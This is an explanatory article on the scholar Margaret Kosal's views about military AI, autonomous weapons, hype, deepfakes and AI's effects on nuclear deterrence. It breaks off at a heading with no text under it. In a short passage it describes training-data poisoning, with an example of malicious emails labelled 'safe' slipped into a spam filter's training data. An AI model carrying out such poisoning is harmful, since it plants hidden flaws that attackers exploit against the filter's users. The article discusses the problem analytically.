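# Margaret Kosal on military artificial intelligence, autonomy and strategic stability

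## Who is Margaret Kosal, and how does she think technology affects war?

Margaret E. Kosal is an American chemist and scholar of international affairs who studies how new technologies affect war and the spread of weapons. She is a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and has advised the US Department of Defense and the Army. Most of her work concerns chemical and biological weapons, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Since about 2019 she has also written and lectured on artificial intelligence (AI) in war, including its possible effects on the nuclear balance. As in her earlier work, she doubts any claim that a technology, including AI, will change warfare by itself.

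### Career

Kosal earned a chemistry degree at the University of Southern California in 1995 and a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2002, according to her May 2024 curriculum vitae. Her dissertation was about solids she built from porphyrins, ring-shaped molecules like the one that holds iron in blood. Before finishing it, she co-founded a company, ChemSensing, and worked there as senior scientist until 2003. The company's main idea was an artificial nose, an array of dyes that change color on contact with a vapor, in a pattern that identifies the chemical. Federal grants paid for her work on versions that would detect explosives, or poisons that terrorists might put in liquids.

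She then moved into weapons policy, first with fellowships at the Monterey Institute and Stanford. From September 2005 to August 2007 she was a science and technology adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, in the branch responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. Georgia Tech hired her in 2007. She took leave in 2012 and 2013 to serve as a senior adviser in the strategy group of the Army's chief of staff. She has lectured on her move into weapons policy under the title "From Beakers to Bombs". The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's biography, *Margaret Kosal*, lists her as a full professor as of August 2025.

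Her ties to the defense establishment are still close. Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Researcher Joins DoD-Funded Team to Explore Military AI-Human Teams* (2024) describes a project she joined that year on teams of soldiers and AI systems. The researchers are testing whether algorithms can help military staff who have too much information and too little time to decide. Part of the work is a "digital twin", a software model of a human operator. Kosal said the emphasis was on "human-centered and trustworthy AI" that complies with international law. Her part is small, about $60,000 of a $1 million contract, but it shows that she wants American forces to use AI well and is not campaigning to keep it from them.

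Her curriculum vitae lists these writings and talks with AI or autonomy in the title:

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare" | Lecture at a Canadian military college |
| December 2019 | "New Dimensions of Risk Reduction: AI and Strategic Stability" | Briefing at expert talks in Moscow |
| February 2020 | "Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Governance" | Briefing to a regional expert group in Singapore |
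| 2020 | "AI and the Global Security Environment" | Article in *Security Index* |
| July 2021 | "Biotech, AI, and Autonomy: Needs, Capabilities, and Threats" | Keynote to a Defense Department study group |
| August 2021 | "Artificial Intelligence: Unpacking Technical, Political, Rhetorical, and Security Factors" | Chapter in a volume she edited |
| October 2022 | "National and International Security Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology" | Talk at a science-policy forum |
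| January 2024 | "Dual-use challenges related to drug discovery and development", with AI among its topics | Talk at a British conference on chemical and biological weapons |
| February 2024 | "AI: Untangling Emerging Threats, Policy, and Hype Related to WMD Proliferation" | Article under journal review in May 2024 |

The Moscow meeting was an example of Track II diplomacy, in which experts from different countries talk informally without officially representing their governments. Judging by the titles, Kosal's interest has shifted from warfare and nuclear risk between great powers in 2019 and 2020 to whether AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction (WMD) by 2024, a question much closer to her training. In spring 2024 she was also one of four American specialists in chemical and biological security who reviewed a test of large language models for a report to the National Security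 Council.

AI is still a small part of her published work. Her curriculum vitae lists seventeen refereed journal articles as published or accepted, and none has AI in its title. Her views on the subject appear in policy papers, book chapters and talks, which leave less room for argument and evidence.

### Deterrence, stability and autonomous weapons

Three terms recur in her writing on AI. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, a government that fires first has to assume that retaliation will destroy its own cities within hours.

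*Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, because the other side could still retaliate. A new technology can disturb it without destroying anything, if one government comes to believe that it could find and eliminate the other's missiles, or fears that the other believes it could do the same.

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software classifies as an enemy radar meets this definition, but a guided missile that flies to a ship its crew has picked out does not. Governments have not agreed on a definition, which complicates regulation, according to *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London. The paper sorts these weapons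 into a crude "minimum viable product", off-the-shelf military equipment, and "boutique" systems, and finds that the risks differ considerably among the three groups.

### Neither determinism nor dismissal

Kosal's general method is clearest in "Emerging Technologies and the Future of Warfare", a short article she wrote with Heather Regnault, then a graduate student at Georgia Tech. The security news site The Cipher Brief published it on November 7, 2019. Kosal and Regnault warn against two opposite errors. The first is technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself decides whether wars start and who wins them. They also count the milder belief that technology is the most important factor as determinism. The second error is to dismiss technology as having no real effect on either the start of wars or their outcome. They call both positions "purist" and say that neither describes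 actual operations.

Kosal and Regnault give the example of Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents set off improvised bombs with ordinary cell phones that anyone could buy. American forces had far more advanced equipment than the insurgents. Kosal and Regnault conclude that commercial technology that an enemy adapts for its own use may be the most significant threat troops face in the field.

Someone who ranked the two sides in this example by the sophistication of their equipment would have missed the danger, and so would someone who thought equipment hardly matters, because the tactic depended on cheap phones and working networks. The example does not show how much technology matters compared with politics, money or strategy. Kosal and Regnault have no measure of that either, and they think researchers have neither defined nor quantified the relevant variables well. They partly blame a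 gap between fields. Scholars of international security, people who study how armed forces develop and buy weapons, and scientists who understand what a device can physically do seldom work from the same facts. Kosal has worked in or close to each of these fields, which partly explains why the gap bothers her.

She had made a related point that February with Philip Breedlove, a retired Air Force general who had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Their paper, "Emerging Technologies and National Security", appeared in *Governance in an Emerging New World*, a Hoover Institution series that the former secretary of state George Shultz convened. Breedlove and Kosal warn against assuming that whatever is possible is inevitable. They write that what people do with an invention depends more often on political decisions, regional threats, economics and culture.

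By contrast, RUSI calls the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable, because the technology is available and some users would benefit from it. This argument considers what buyers want as well as what engineers can make, so it is not purely deterministic. But on Kosal's approach, it would still leave open the important questions of which governments would buy such weapons and whether their officers would trust them enough to use them.

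Breedlove and Kosal spend several pages on scholarship about the Soviet Union, where military writers were discussing a coming revolution in military affairs in classified publications as early as 1962. Yet the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work they summarize, found that a centralized and secretive system made it hard for the Soviet military to innovate and to put innovations to use.

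Breedlove and Kosal do not always follow their own warning. They say the United States will need "more revolutionary capabilities" to stay dominant. They ask whether "we" want to connect soldiers' minds to computers and reply, "We may be forced to go to that." They presumably mean pressure from competition with rivals and not from the technology itself, but they don't say so, and the two can be hard for a planner to tell apart.

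### What makes a technology disruptive

Breedlove and Kosal define a disruptive technology as an innovation, or a new use of existing technology, that "triggers unexpected effects and also upsets the established way of doing things". This is narrower than the common usage in writing on military technology, where "disruptive" often means "new and impressive".

Under this definition a technology can be disruptive without being new, as the phone bomb was, since every part of it was familiar. Some brilliant new inventions disrupt nothing because they never leave the laboratory, the start-up developing them fails, or few people buy them. Kosal and Regnault write in The Cipher Brief that in the overwhelming number of cases an advance either never reaches the market or spreads only narrowly. This is an informed generalization, since they give no count.

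This is why Kosal puts so much weight on adoption. However good the prototype, no one can fight with a weapon until an armed force adopts it. Breedlove and Kosal therefore treat how widely a technology spreads as a useful test of whether it is disruptive. They also think adoption matters because news of discoveries now travels too fast for any country to count on keeping one to itself, so having access to a technology matters less than recognizing what it could do and being determined to exploit it.

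Dual use makes the problem worse. The term once meant technology that both civilians and soldiers could use. Breedlove and Kosal prefer a newer meaning, knowledge or technology that can be used for both good and harm, because terrorists and other private groups can now misuse things that nobody designed as weapons.

They tie this to deterrence through the American "offset strategies", attempts to make up for an enemy's greater numbers with better technology. The first relied on nuclear weapons to offset Soviet land forces in Europe. The second began in the 1970s with investment in stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and satellites, and the United States showed the results in the Gulf War of 1991. The technology then spread, and rivals closed much of the gap. In 2014 the Pentagon called for a third offset, whose aims included learning systems, joint decision-making by people and machines,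 and networked autonomous weapons. So AI entered American defense planning partly as a way to regain the lead lost as earlier technology spread. If Kosal is right about diffusion, an AI lead could erode in the same way.

The definition works best in hindsight, since nobody can observe unexpected effects in advance, but a planner in 2019 wanted to know which technologies would become disruptive later. Nuclear weapons also fit it awkwardly. Only nine states have them, and no state has used one in war since 1945, but few inventions have done more to upset the established way of doing things. Breedlove and Kosal leave some room for this by calling adoption "one critical measure", and they note that scholars disagree about the criteria. Still, for weapons whose main purpose is to deter, the number of adopters may be a poor measure of the size of the effect.

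### The edited volume

Kosal developed these themes at book length in *Disruptive and Game Changing Technologies in Modern Warfare*, which she edited. The book has a 2020 copyright date, but Springer published the e-book on September 27, 2019 and the hardcover on October 8. Students wrote or co-wrote eight of its eleven chapters. The Cipher Brief article, which came out a month after the book, also serves as a guide to the book's three themes.

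The first theme is how armed forces and markets adopt a technology, how it spreads, and how governments try to control it. Kosal and Regnault observe in The Cipher Brief that international rules tend to come late because states compete to write standards that suit themselves, and they give the internet as an example. They also report that some people see international governance as a way to hold back American capabilities.

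Kosal and Regnault also ask whether AI, machine learning and biotechnology could alter nuclear stability, but they don't answer the question. They relate it to the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and others, less sure of its intentions, arm in turn. They write that the suggestion that emerging technologies will produce a new class of weapons and redraw the geopolitical map "remains to be realized".

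The third theme is military operations, including aviation, transport and supply. These get less public attention than armed robots, but Kosal and Regnault think the American experience with precision weapons suggests that a force benefits from new technology when it builds that technology into a new way of fighting.

Kosal wrote neither of the two chapters with AI or autonomy in their titles. Peter Exline wrote *Machine Learning in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Fight* (2020), and S. Schmitt wrote "Attempting to Predict the Proliferation of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". According to her curriculum vitae, Kosal's own chapters are one on the life sciences and strategic stability and another, with J.W. Stayton, on whether metamaterials, engineered materials that could hide objects from sensors, threaten the global status quo. Her judgments on machine learning appear instead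 in the paper with Breedlove and the AI articles that followed it.

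## What does Kosal think AI can do for armed forces, and what does she call hype?

Kosal expects AI to help armed forces mainly by combining reports from many sensors, advising commanders and defending computer networks. She is much less confident that it can predict what an enemy will do, and she thinks much of the alarm about AI weapons is speculative. She set out these views in 2019 and 2020, before the wide use of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write.

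### Chess and submarines

Kosal's most technical discussion of AI is a short part of her 2019 Hoover paper with Breedlove. Breedlove and Kosal describe machine learning as using large computing power to extract useful information from large amounts of data. They then compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a Swedish defense study of submarine incursions into Sweden's waters between 1986 and 1995.

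In chess, both players can see every piece, a legal capture always succeeds, and the aim never changes. The Swedish analysts, by contrast, had a limited set of reports, some more reliable than others. They wanted a program to learn patterns from past observations and use incoming intelligence to predict future ones.

At best, the program had a 54% chance of predicting correctly to within 5 kilometers and 48 minutes. If a submarine might appear anywhere in 10,000 square kilometers of coastal water at any time of day, a random guess would be that accurate only about once in 2,000 tries. A navy with the 54% forecast could send a helicopter to the right area more than half the time and would waste some fuel when the forecast was wrong, but firing a weapon on such a forecast would be far harder to justify.

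The 54% figure comes from a simulation of the method, not from real submarine hunts. In the passage Breedlove and Kosal quote, the Swedish researchers said such prediction rules should be very useful "if they can be approached in practice". Breedlove and Kosal cite the study as evidence that effective military machine learning "is not science fiction", but a simulation cannot establish that.

They also wrongly call Deep Blue's victory one of the most remarkable successes of machine learning. Deep Blue relied mainly on search, examining up to about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers had largely written and tuned by hand, with advice from chess masters. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind had announced in 2017, would have been a better example because it learned chess by playing against itself.

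The contrast still holds despite the mistake, because it depends on the nature of chess, not on how the computer played it. A correct description would have strengthened it. Deep Blue could search ahead because the rules of chess determine exactly which positions can follow from each move. War has no such rules for what can follow from moving a brigade, so a faster computer would not solve the problem.

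Breedlove and Kosal conclude that expectations for security uses "must be tempered accordingly", because the information will be incomplete and of unknown accuracy, people will not behave predictably, and even the desired outcome may be in doubt. They acknowledge that the most advanced American work on analyzing images is surely classified, so an outsider's estimate in 2019 could have been too low.

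### What she expects AI to do

Kosal wrote "AI and Global Security Environment" for a Russian-American seminar on reducing nuclear risks. The article appeared in *Strategic (In)security* (2020), an issue that the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, devoted to her paper and one by the retired American general Peter Zwack. She calls the effect of AI on strategic stability speculative and offers her examples as illustrations, not predictions.

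Kosal argues that people can absorb only so much data, especially when time is short. Machine learning could merge data from sensors, communications networks and other devices. For example, a radar may detect a moving object, a camera may show a truck and a radio receiver may pick up a conversation, and a person or a program has to work out whether all three come from the same vehicle. Kosal's example is Project Maven, which she describes as the Pentagon's first attempt at this, aimed at finding Islamic State fighters.

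Kosal next considers using AI to advise commanders. The US Air Force was planning a command system to assign tasks to air, space and cyber forces. She says a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would generate, test and refine hypotheses to help people make decisions.

In network defense, AI could detect unusual activity, find weak points and isolate or repair affected machines. The National Security Agency's Sharkseer program already checked email entering Defense Department servers for malicious software. Kosal also credits a 2016 DARPA contest with cutting the time needed to detect intrusions from days to seconds. The programs in that contest found and patched flaws in software the organizers prepared for it, so their speed does not carry over directly to a working military network.

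Except for the contest, she describes what these programs were for but gives no measure of how well they worked. Her list is a reasonable guide to what the Pentagon wanted from AI in 2020, but weak evidence of what AI could do at the time.

### Bad data and cheap countermeasures

Kosal writes, in a single sentence, that incorrect training data (the examples from which a program learns) could create vulnerabilities that an attacker might exploit. For example, if an intruder adds malicious emails labeled "safe" to an email filter's training data, the filter may later let similar emails through. An engineer who inspects the filter's code won't find the error, because it lies in what the filter learned.

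Data can mislead even when no one has sabotaged it. Kosal notes that researchers have documented human bias in systems such as facial recognition, and she gives an example from chemistry, her own field. Xiwen Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that human habits had skewed the records of chemical reactions and hindered the search for new compounds. Chemists return to familiar ingredients and conditions, and a program that learns from their records picks up the same preferences. Kosal quotes the chemist Joshua Schrier, who thought it was a shame to build "an algorithm that's just as stupid as humans".

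She warns that the same thing could happen in more consequential decisions. An army's records of roadside bombs, for instance, depend on where patrols drove as well as where insurgents planted them. A program trained on those records might rate a road as safe only because no patrol had driven on it. The chemistry example is helpful because the chemists were repeating what had worked before, as soldiers do, with no obvious prejudice or carelessness.

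The last weakness Kosal describes is that people can try to keep AI from recognizing them. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks, pointed lasers at facial recognition cameras and wrapped themselves in metallic emergency blankets to hide their body heat. Kosal cites them in response to a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which imagined a future in which AI surveillance would end guerrilla warfare. She thinks too few people study how an adversary might use simple tricks like the protesters'.

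The protesters show that people will try to defeat surveillance, but Kosal has no figures on how many of them escaped identification. Governments can also outlaw simple methods of avoiding identification, as Hong Kong's did when it banned masks at protests in October 2019.

Some defense officials now think that hiding has become nearly impossible. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a report by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), states that in today's warfare "there is no place to hide", because sensors are everywhere and armies constantly intercept signals. SCSP drew on the views of more than a hundred people in government, industry, finance and universities, so this is a widespread opinion, not a measurement. It also concerns detection more than identification. A drone operator may see that someone is under the blanket without learning who it is. Kosal's countermeasures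 look stronger against identification than against detection, and an artillery crew may only need to detect a target.

### Hype and "Slaughterbots"

Kosal objects to hype as much on political grounds as on technical ones. "In geopolitics, rhetoric matters", she writes. She thinks much of the concern about offensive AI rests on worst cases, which range from hard-headed scenarios to "Hollywood-like fantasy". Frightening worst cases easily attract media attention, especially in rich countries, and can then drive policy without anyone intending it. She has a similar complaint about 3D printing.

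Kosal's main example of hype is "Slaughterbots", a short film released in 2017 by campaigners for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. It shows palm-sized drones that find people by facial recognition and kill them with small explosive charges. Kosal refers readers to a critique by the military analyst Paul Scharre instead of arguing against the film herself. Scharre accepted that much of the technology was plausible but doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones, that terrorists could get them in large numbers, or that defenders would be helpless.

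The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, and three colleagues replied to Scharre in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018. Their strongest argument is that weapons that pick their own targets don't each need an operator, so a small group could launch a great many at once, whereas killing thousands of people with rifles takes many shooters. On this view, the danger comes from cheap mass production, and a treaty would do the most good before production begins.

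Kosal doesn't answer this in her article. She could say that an attack can be possible without being likely. That is true, but governments prepare for unlikely attacks when the harm would be large enough. She also doesn't name any policy that the film changed. Her article is a weak rebuttal of "Slaughterbots", though her general warning is sensible, because money and attention spent on a vivid danger can't be spent on a duller one.

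Kosal has since served on a committee that takes a more favorable view of fiction. Its 2026 report to the US Army, the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise*, recommends novels and films as "valid inputs" to planning. One of its examples is a film in which swarms of autonomous drones recognize their targets from images and crash into them. The committee admits that it chose its examples with hindsight and that many other inventions of science fiction have never appeared. The two views are compatible because a planner can use a story to consider more possibilities without treating it as a forecast. But the recommendation does mean that showing a worst case is not a reason to ignore a film.

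The committee also thinks a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one. It cites Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and gives autonomous technologies as an example. If that is right, someone skeptical of AI hype could be correct for several years and still leave an army unprepared.

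Sellers also create hype, though Kosal's article barely mentions this. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that people now use the term for almost any system that automates a complex task. They add that journalists often seem to repeat, without checking, the marketing of Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to armed forces. Sales claims may lead governments to buy systems that do not work as promised, which is a different risk from the bans that frightening films may encourage.

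### General AI since 2019

In 2019 Breedlove and Kosal wrote that, despite decades of effort, the "quantum leap" to a generalized AI system had not happened. They described a system that would take a simply stated question, break it into the right smaller questions, find its own data and request any it lacked. It would analyze the data in unexpected and perhaps creative ways, even with few precedents. Computing power and storage would not meaningfully limit it, and it would improve its own analysis without further help from programmers.

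They were right about 2019, but by December 2026 AI has done most of what they described. People give an AI agent a goal in a few sentences, and it divides up the work, looks for information, writes and runs programs, and corrects many of its own mistakes. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which surely counts as creative analysis without a precedent to copy.

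Two parts of the definition are still not fully met. Computing power limits every system, and probably always will. Self-improvement is only partial, because people still run the leading laboratories, though AI writes most of the code there and does a growing share of the research. Breedlove and Kosal had assigned narrow systems, which experts set up by hand for one kind of analysis, to "the current day and the near future", a period that lasted only a few years.

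### Is battlefield data still the obstacle?

More capable AI does not necessarily give an army better information. A program that reasons well about an inaccurate report can still reach a wrong conclusion. Breedlove and Kosal's point about data therefore needs to be tested separately from the AI's capability, and the answer differs by task.

Some of what Kosal listed in 2020 is now on sale. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image-recognition programs pick out vehicles and changes in terrain, and language programs search text for signs of where hostile forces are and what they intend. Palantir says users can set automatic alerts and ask questions in plain English. This is very close to the merging of sensor data that Kosal had in mind, but a company's description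 does not show how accurate the product is.

Facial recognition raises the same difficulty. Clearview AI, another American company, says it has collected 10 billion face images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. It has offered its service to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues say the system's overall reliability remains unclear. An online photograph and a face in a war zone may differ in light, angle, age or injury, and collecting more images does not remove those differences.

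The obstacles to predicting events look much the same as in 2019. SCSP and CETaS's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) assesses whether current AI can warn governments of surprises, often ones that an adversary causes. CETaS is a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The first two challenges the report lists are data that is scarce, inconsistent and hard to combine, and modeling the decisions of individuals. Breedlove and Kosal had described both problems when they compared chess with security.

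Strategic warning is harder for AI than most battlefield work. Invasions are rare, so a program has few to learn from, but a drone unit can film hundreds of vehicles in a week and people can check many of the labels. AI should therefore be much better at spotting a tank than at predicting an attack. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. Breedlove and Kosal's warning was too broad because it covered recognition and prediction together.

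Even plentiful data about war can go out of date, whereas the rules of chess stay fixed even as openings go out of fashion. The people SCSP consulted thought that lessons from Iraq and Afghanistan were quickly losing relevance. A program trained on data from those wars would have the same problem, and an enemy who learns what it detects can deliberately change his habits.

Armies also use language models in places where mistakes do less harm. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defense institute IDSA, cites reports that China has deployed DeepSeek's models in hospitals and soldier training. Other uses it lists include transport routes, staff rotations and equipment maintenance. The US Army's public affairs staff used the Army's own language model to draft the press release about the model. Records for this kind of work are usually in better order than reports from a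 battle, and someone can correct an error the next day.

### People working with AI

If the data is doubtful, much depends on whether the person receiving the advice notices. Wood and colleagues review concerns that AI advice may make such problems harder to notice. People tend to trust a machine's recommendations too readily (automation bias) and to prefer acting to waiting. How a system presents a choice can also affect the decision. Critics fear that these effects will lead to more harm to civilians and leave commanders with less real control.

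In 2024 Kosal joined a project on human-AI teams led by the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Its researchers planned to model a team of people and AI in a difficult setting, such as a combat zone, and to measure how well skilled operators can work with it. They hoped the results would also help in disaster relief and public health. Kosal was to contribute her knowledge of new technologies in national security and help solve legal and ethical concerns.

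Measuring the team is better than measuring the program alone. Even an accurate program can make a team worse if its users stop checking it, and a mediocre program may help users who know when to ignore it. The most informative trials would give operators bad advice under time pressure to see whether they reject it.

### The Army committee

Kosal was one of twelve members of the National Academies committee, which she had joined by January 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Nunn School's Kosal Joins NASEM Committee on Army's Technological Preparedness* (2025). The Army paid for the study and asked whether its main research programs would protect it from technological surprise. The findings are the committee's collective view, so we can't infer from them what Kosal thinks about each point.

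The committee examined four lists of priority technologies, from the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force's research laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, and AI appears in all of them. Two of the Army's ten main programs deal directly with her subject, one on AI for moving and maneuvering forces and the other on teams of people and autonomous systems. A newer supplementary program is meant to connect sensors and autonomous vehicles through an AI network.

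To test the programs, the committee wrote fictional scenarios and checked whether the research covered the technologies in them. It judged the programs generally well focused, including those on AI, and sufficient for the futures that the Army can anticipate. The test didn't measure the quality of the research, so a program could cover the right subject and still produce nothing useful. The committee said that it would need more detailed project data to decide whether any program deserved more or less money.

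The committee believes that private investment in some of the research areas is orders of magnitude higher than the Army's, so it wants the Army to check whether its money should go to early research or to adopting what companies have already made. One scenario that could involve AI concerned disinformation. Civilian companies were already working on the problem, so the committee suggested that the Army might do better to follow their progress and use the results.

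The committee also concluded that the Army can reduce the risk of technological surprise but cannot eliminate it. One reason is that there may already be more information and misinformation than analysts can connect. Kosal had hoped in 2020 that AI would relieve this overload. The committee adds that any new technology, including AI, must keep working when networks fail, supplies run short and units are scattered.

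## Does Kosal think AI and autonomous weapons weaken nuclear deterrence?

Kosal thinks AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, but she doesn't claim that it will. In her 2020 article for the PIR Center, she calls the effect of AI on strategic stability speculative and offers her scenarios as illustrations. She covers the nuclear uses of AI in a single paragraph and discusses accidents, autonomous weapons and faked videos separately. In most of her scenarios, AI changes how safe a government believes its missiles are or how long its leaders have to think, rather than the nuclear weapons themselves.

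### Less time to decide

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Kosal writes that people who discuss AI and nuclear stability most often mention its use in launch on warning, and that this use could leave another nuclear state less time to decide. She doesn't spell out how, but presumably, if one side uses AI to recognize a launch and prepare its reply several minutes sooner, the other has to expect a faster reply to anything that looks like an attack, such as a test flight. The other side's leaders would then have less time to explain the mistake and more reason to act before they are sure what is happening.

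Faster warning could also make a crisis safer. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article that covers both sides of the debate. Suppose analysts need ten minutes to confirm a launch, and software cuts this to two. The same software could give a president eight more minutes to check the report, or allow the generals to plan to fire eight minutes earlier.

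None of this helps if the warning is false. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz notes that nobody has a large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train warning software on simulated ones. He also fears that a future officer might trust the software too much to do what Petrov did. The Soviet system did not use machine learning, so although the case shows that a person can catch a false alarm, it is little evidence of how often AI would be wrong.

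### Finding hidden missiles

Kosal's most developed argument concerns survivable forces, the nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to destroy in a first strike. She argues that a military could take programs that recognize objects in images and pick out faint signals, and combine them with many sensors or put them on autonomous vehicles, to find targets and guide weapons to them. Submarines and missile trucks depend on staying hidden, so an attacker might be able to destroy them. A first strike would then be more plausible because the attacker would expect less retaliation. Kosal cites a 2018 report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

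She adds that such a capability may undermine stability even if its owner doesn't intend to use it. An adversary can't be sure of that and may take precautions against the worst case.

An invented example shows how these two arguments fit together. A small nuclear power keeps 40 missiles, each on its own truck. Its generals used to think that a larger rival could destroy about half of them, leaving about 20 to retaliate. The rival then buys a fleet of drones and software to search their images. The generals now estimate that the rival has a 95% chance of destroying any given truck, so on average two would survive. If each truck's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none would survive is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

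A rival would be reckless to attack at these odds, because there is an 87% chance that at least one missile would survive to retaliate with. But its chance of escaping retaliation has risen from practically zero to about one in eight, which is enough to support Kosal's claim that a first strike becomes more plausible.

Suppose soldiers from the two countries clash at the border. The small power's generals don't know whether 95% is right. The software may work badly, and the rival may have no plan to attack, but the generals take precautions anyway. They send the trucks out of their bases, let local commanders fire if they lose contact with headquarters, and prepare to launch on warning. Each precaution makes a disarming strike harder, but the last two also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. The rival's analysts see the trucks leaving their bases, which could also look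 like preparation for an attack.

The small power could hedge more safely by building more trucks. With 80, four would survive on average, and the chance of losing them all would be below 2%. But building them would take years, and the rival might respond by buying more drones.

Horowitz doubts that finding the missiles would be enough. An attacker would have to track every truck at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the trucks before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, describes the same dispute in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Some of the experts he cites think the ocean is too large to search, while others think drones could detect submarines as they leave port or pass through narrow waters.

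AI might also make missiles easier to hide. Lonergan (2025) writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that Geist, whose earlier report Kosal cites, argues that AI may improve military deception and so help nuclear deterrence hold. Kosal's example of protesters in Hong Kong who confused surveillance cameras suggests something similar, since a government could put decoy trucks on the road. If one trick fooled the software about many trucks at once, my assumption of independence would fail, and the attacker could be badly wrong about the whole force.

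These doubts weaken the argument about exposed missiles much more than the argument about hedging, because a government can take dangerous precautions even against a weapon that doesn't work.

### Sudden failures

Kosal also worries about "flash crashes", sudden and catastrophic failures in complex, interconnected systems that use AI. The name comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then mostly recovered.

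Kosal suggests looking at nuclear weapons through the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in certain systems, however careful the operators. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

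The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces and found many near accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for instance, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and neither event was dangerous alone.

AI could produce a similar coincidence at higher speed. One country's software might detect unusual radar signals and recommend a higher alert, which the other country's software would then classify as preparation for war. Both programs could be working as designed, so engineers who tested them separately might never find the problem. Kosal gives no example of her own, and we can't use the theory to estimate how often such failures would occur. Careful organizations have also avoided an accidental nuclear explosion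 for eighty years.

The retired general Peter Zwack, whose paper appeared alongside hers, was more definite. He thought a fault in a weapon or sensor was probably more dangerous than a deliberate decision to start a war. People can reduce this danger by slowing the system down. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (2026), describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which unusual data would automatically slow a nuclear warning system instead of speeding up the alert.

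### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are fake videos or recordings of real people, made with AI. Kosal warned in 2020 that they could be used to impersonate leaders and spread false news, and could also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. She thought states with weak political institutions were most at risk. She listed deepfakes among the "things to watch out for", separately from her discussion of nuclear weapons, but they could matter in a nuclear crisis.

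India and Pakistan had such a crisis in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz report that synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They argue that a fake can do harm even if nobody fully believes it, because uncertainty may make caution look like weakness. The case shows that people will make nuclear deepfakes during a war, but it doesn't show that the audio influenced either government. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on May 10.

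Kosal hoped that technical checks would help. Broadcasters can put hidden watermarks in their videos, and analysts can look for statistical traces of editing. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that a copy matches the original, but it can't verify an anonymous clip that has no original for comparison. In a crisis, calling the commander in the recording directly may be more useful than any of these checks.

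### Autonomous weapons and swarms

Kosal spoke about autonomous weapons and deterrence at a closed-door meeting in 2017, according to Georgia Tech's *Kosal Participates in Halcyon Dialogue on Robotics and Autonomy* (2017). In 2020 she still considered it unresolved whether autonomy makes the world more or less stable, but she didn't set out the arguments on each side.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But governments may also send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot, and so have more such incidents.

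Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, finds a similar tension in deterrence. A threat may be more credible if a machine will carry it out automatically. But deterrence also requires reassurance, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. If a government can't call off its machines, its adversary has little reason to believe its promise of restraint.

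Kosal singles out swarms, groups of autonomous vehicles that coordinate their movements. She describes formations of more than ten cheap drones that might overwhelm the defenses of troops or ships. A ship that can shoot down twenty drones before they arrive is in serious trouble if a hundred come at once. Kosal noted that the scenarios people imagined would require advances in AI.

Kosal does not connect swarms to her argument about hidden missiles, though Johnson does. He describes swarms that search for mobile launchers and submarines, and others that disable air defenses before a larger attack. Even a swarm meant for conventional war could therefore make a weaker nuclear power fear that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

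Kosal expected "the calculus" to change as autonomous systems began to move independently and take on broader tasks. She didn't say in which direction.

### Was there always a human in the loop?

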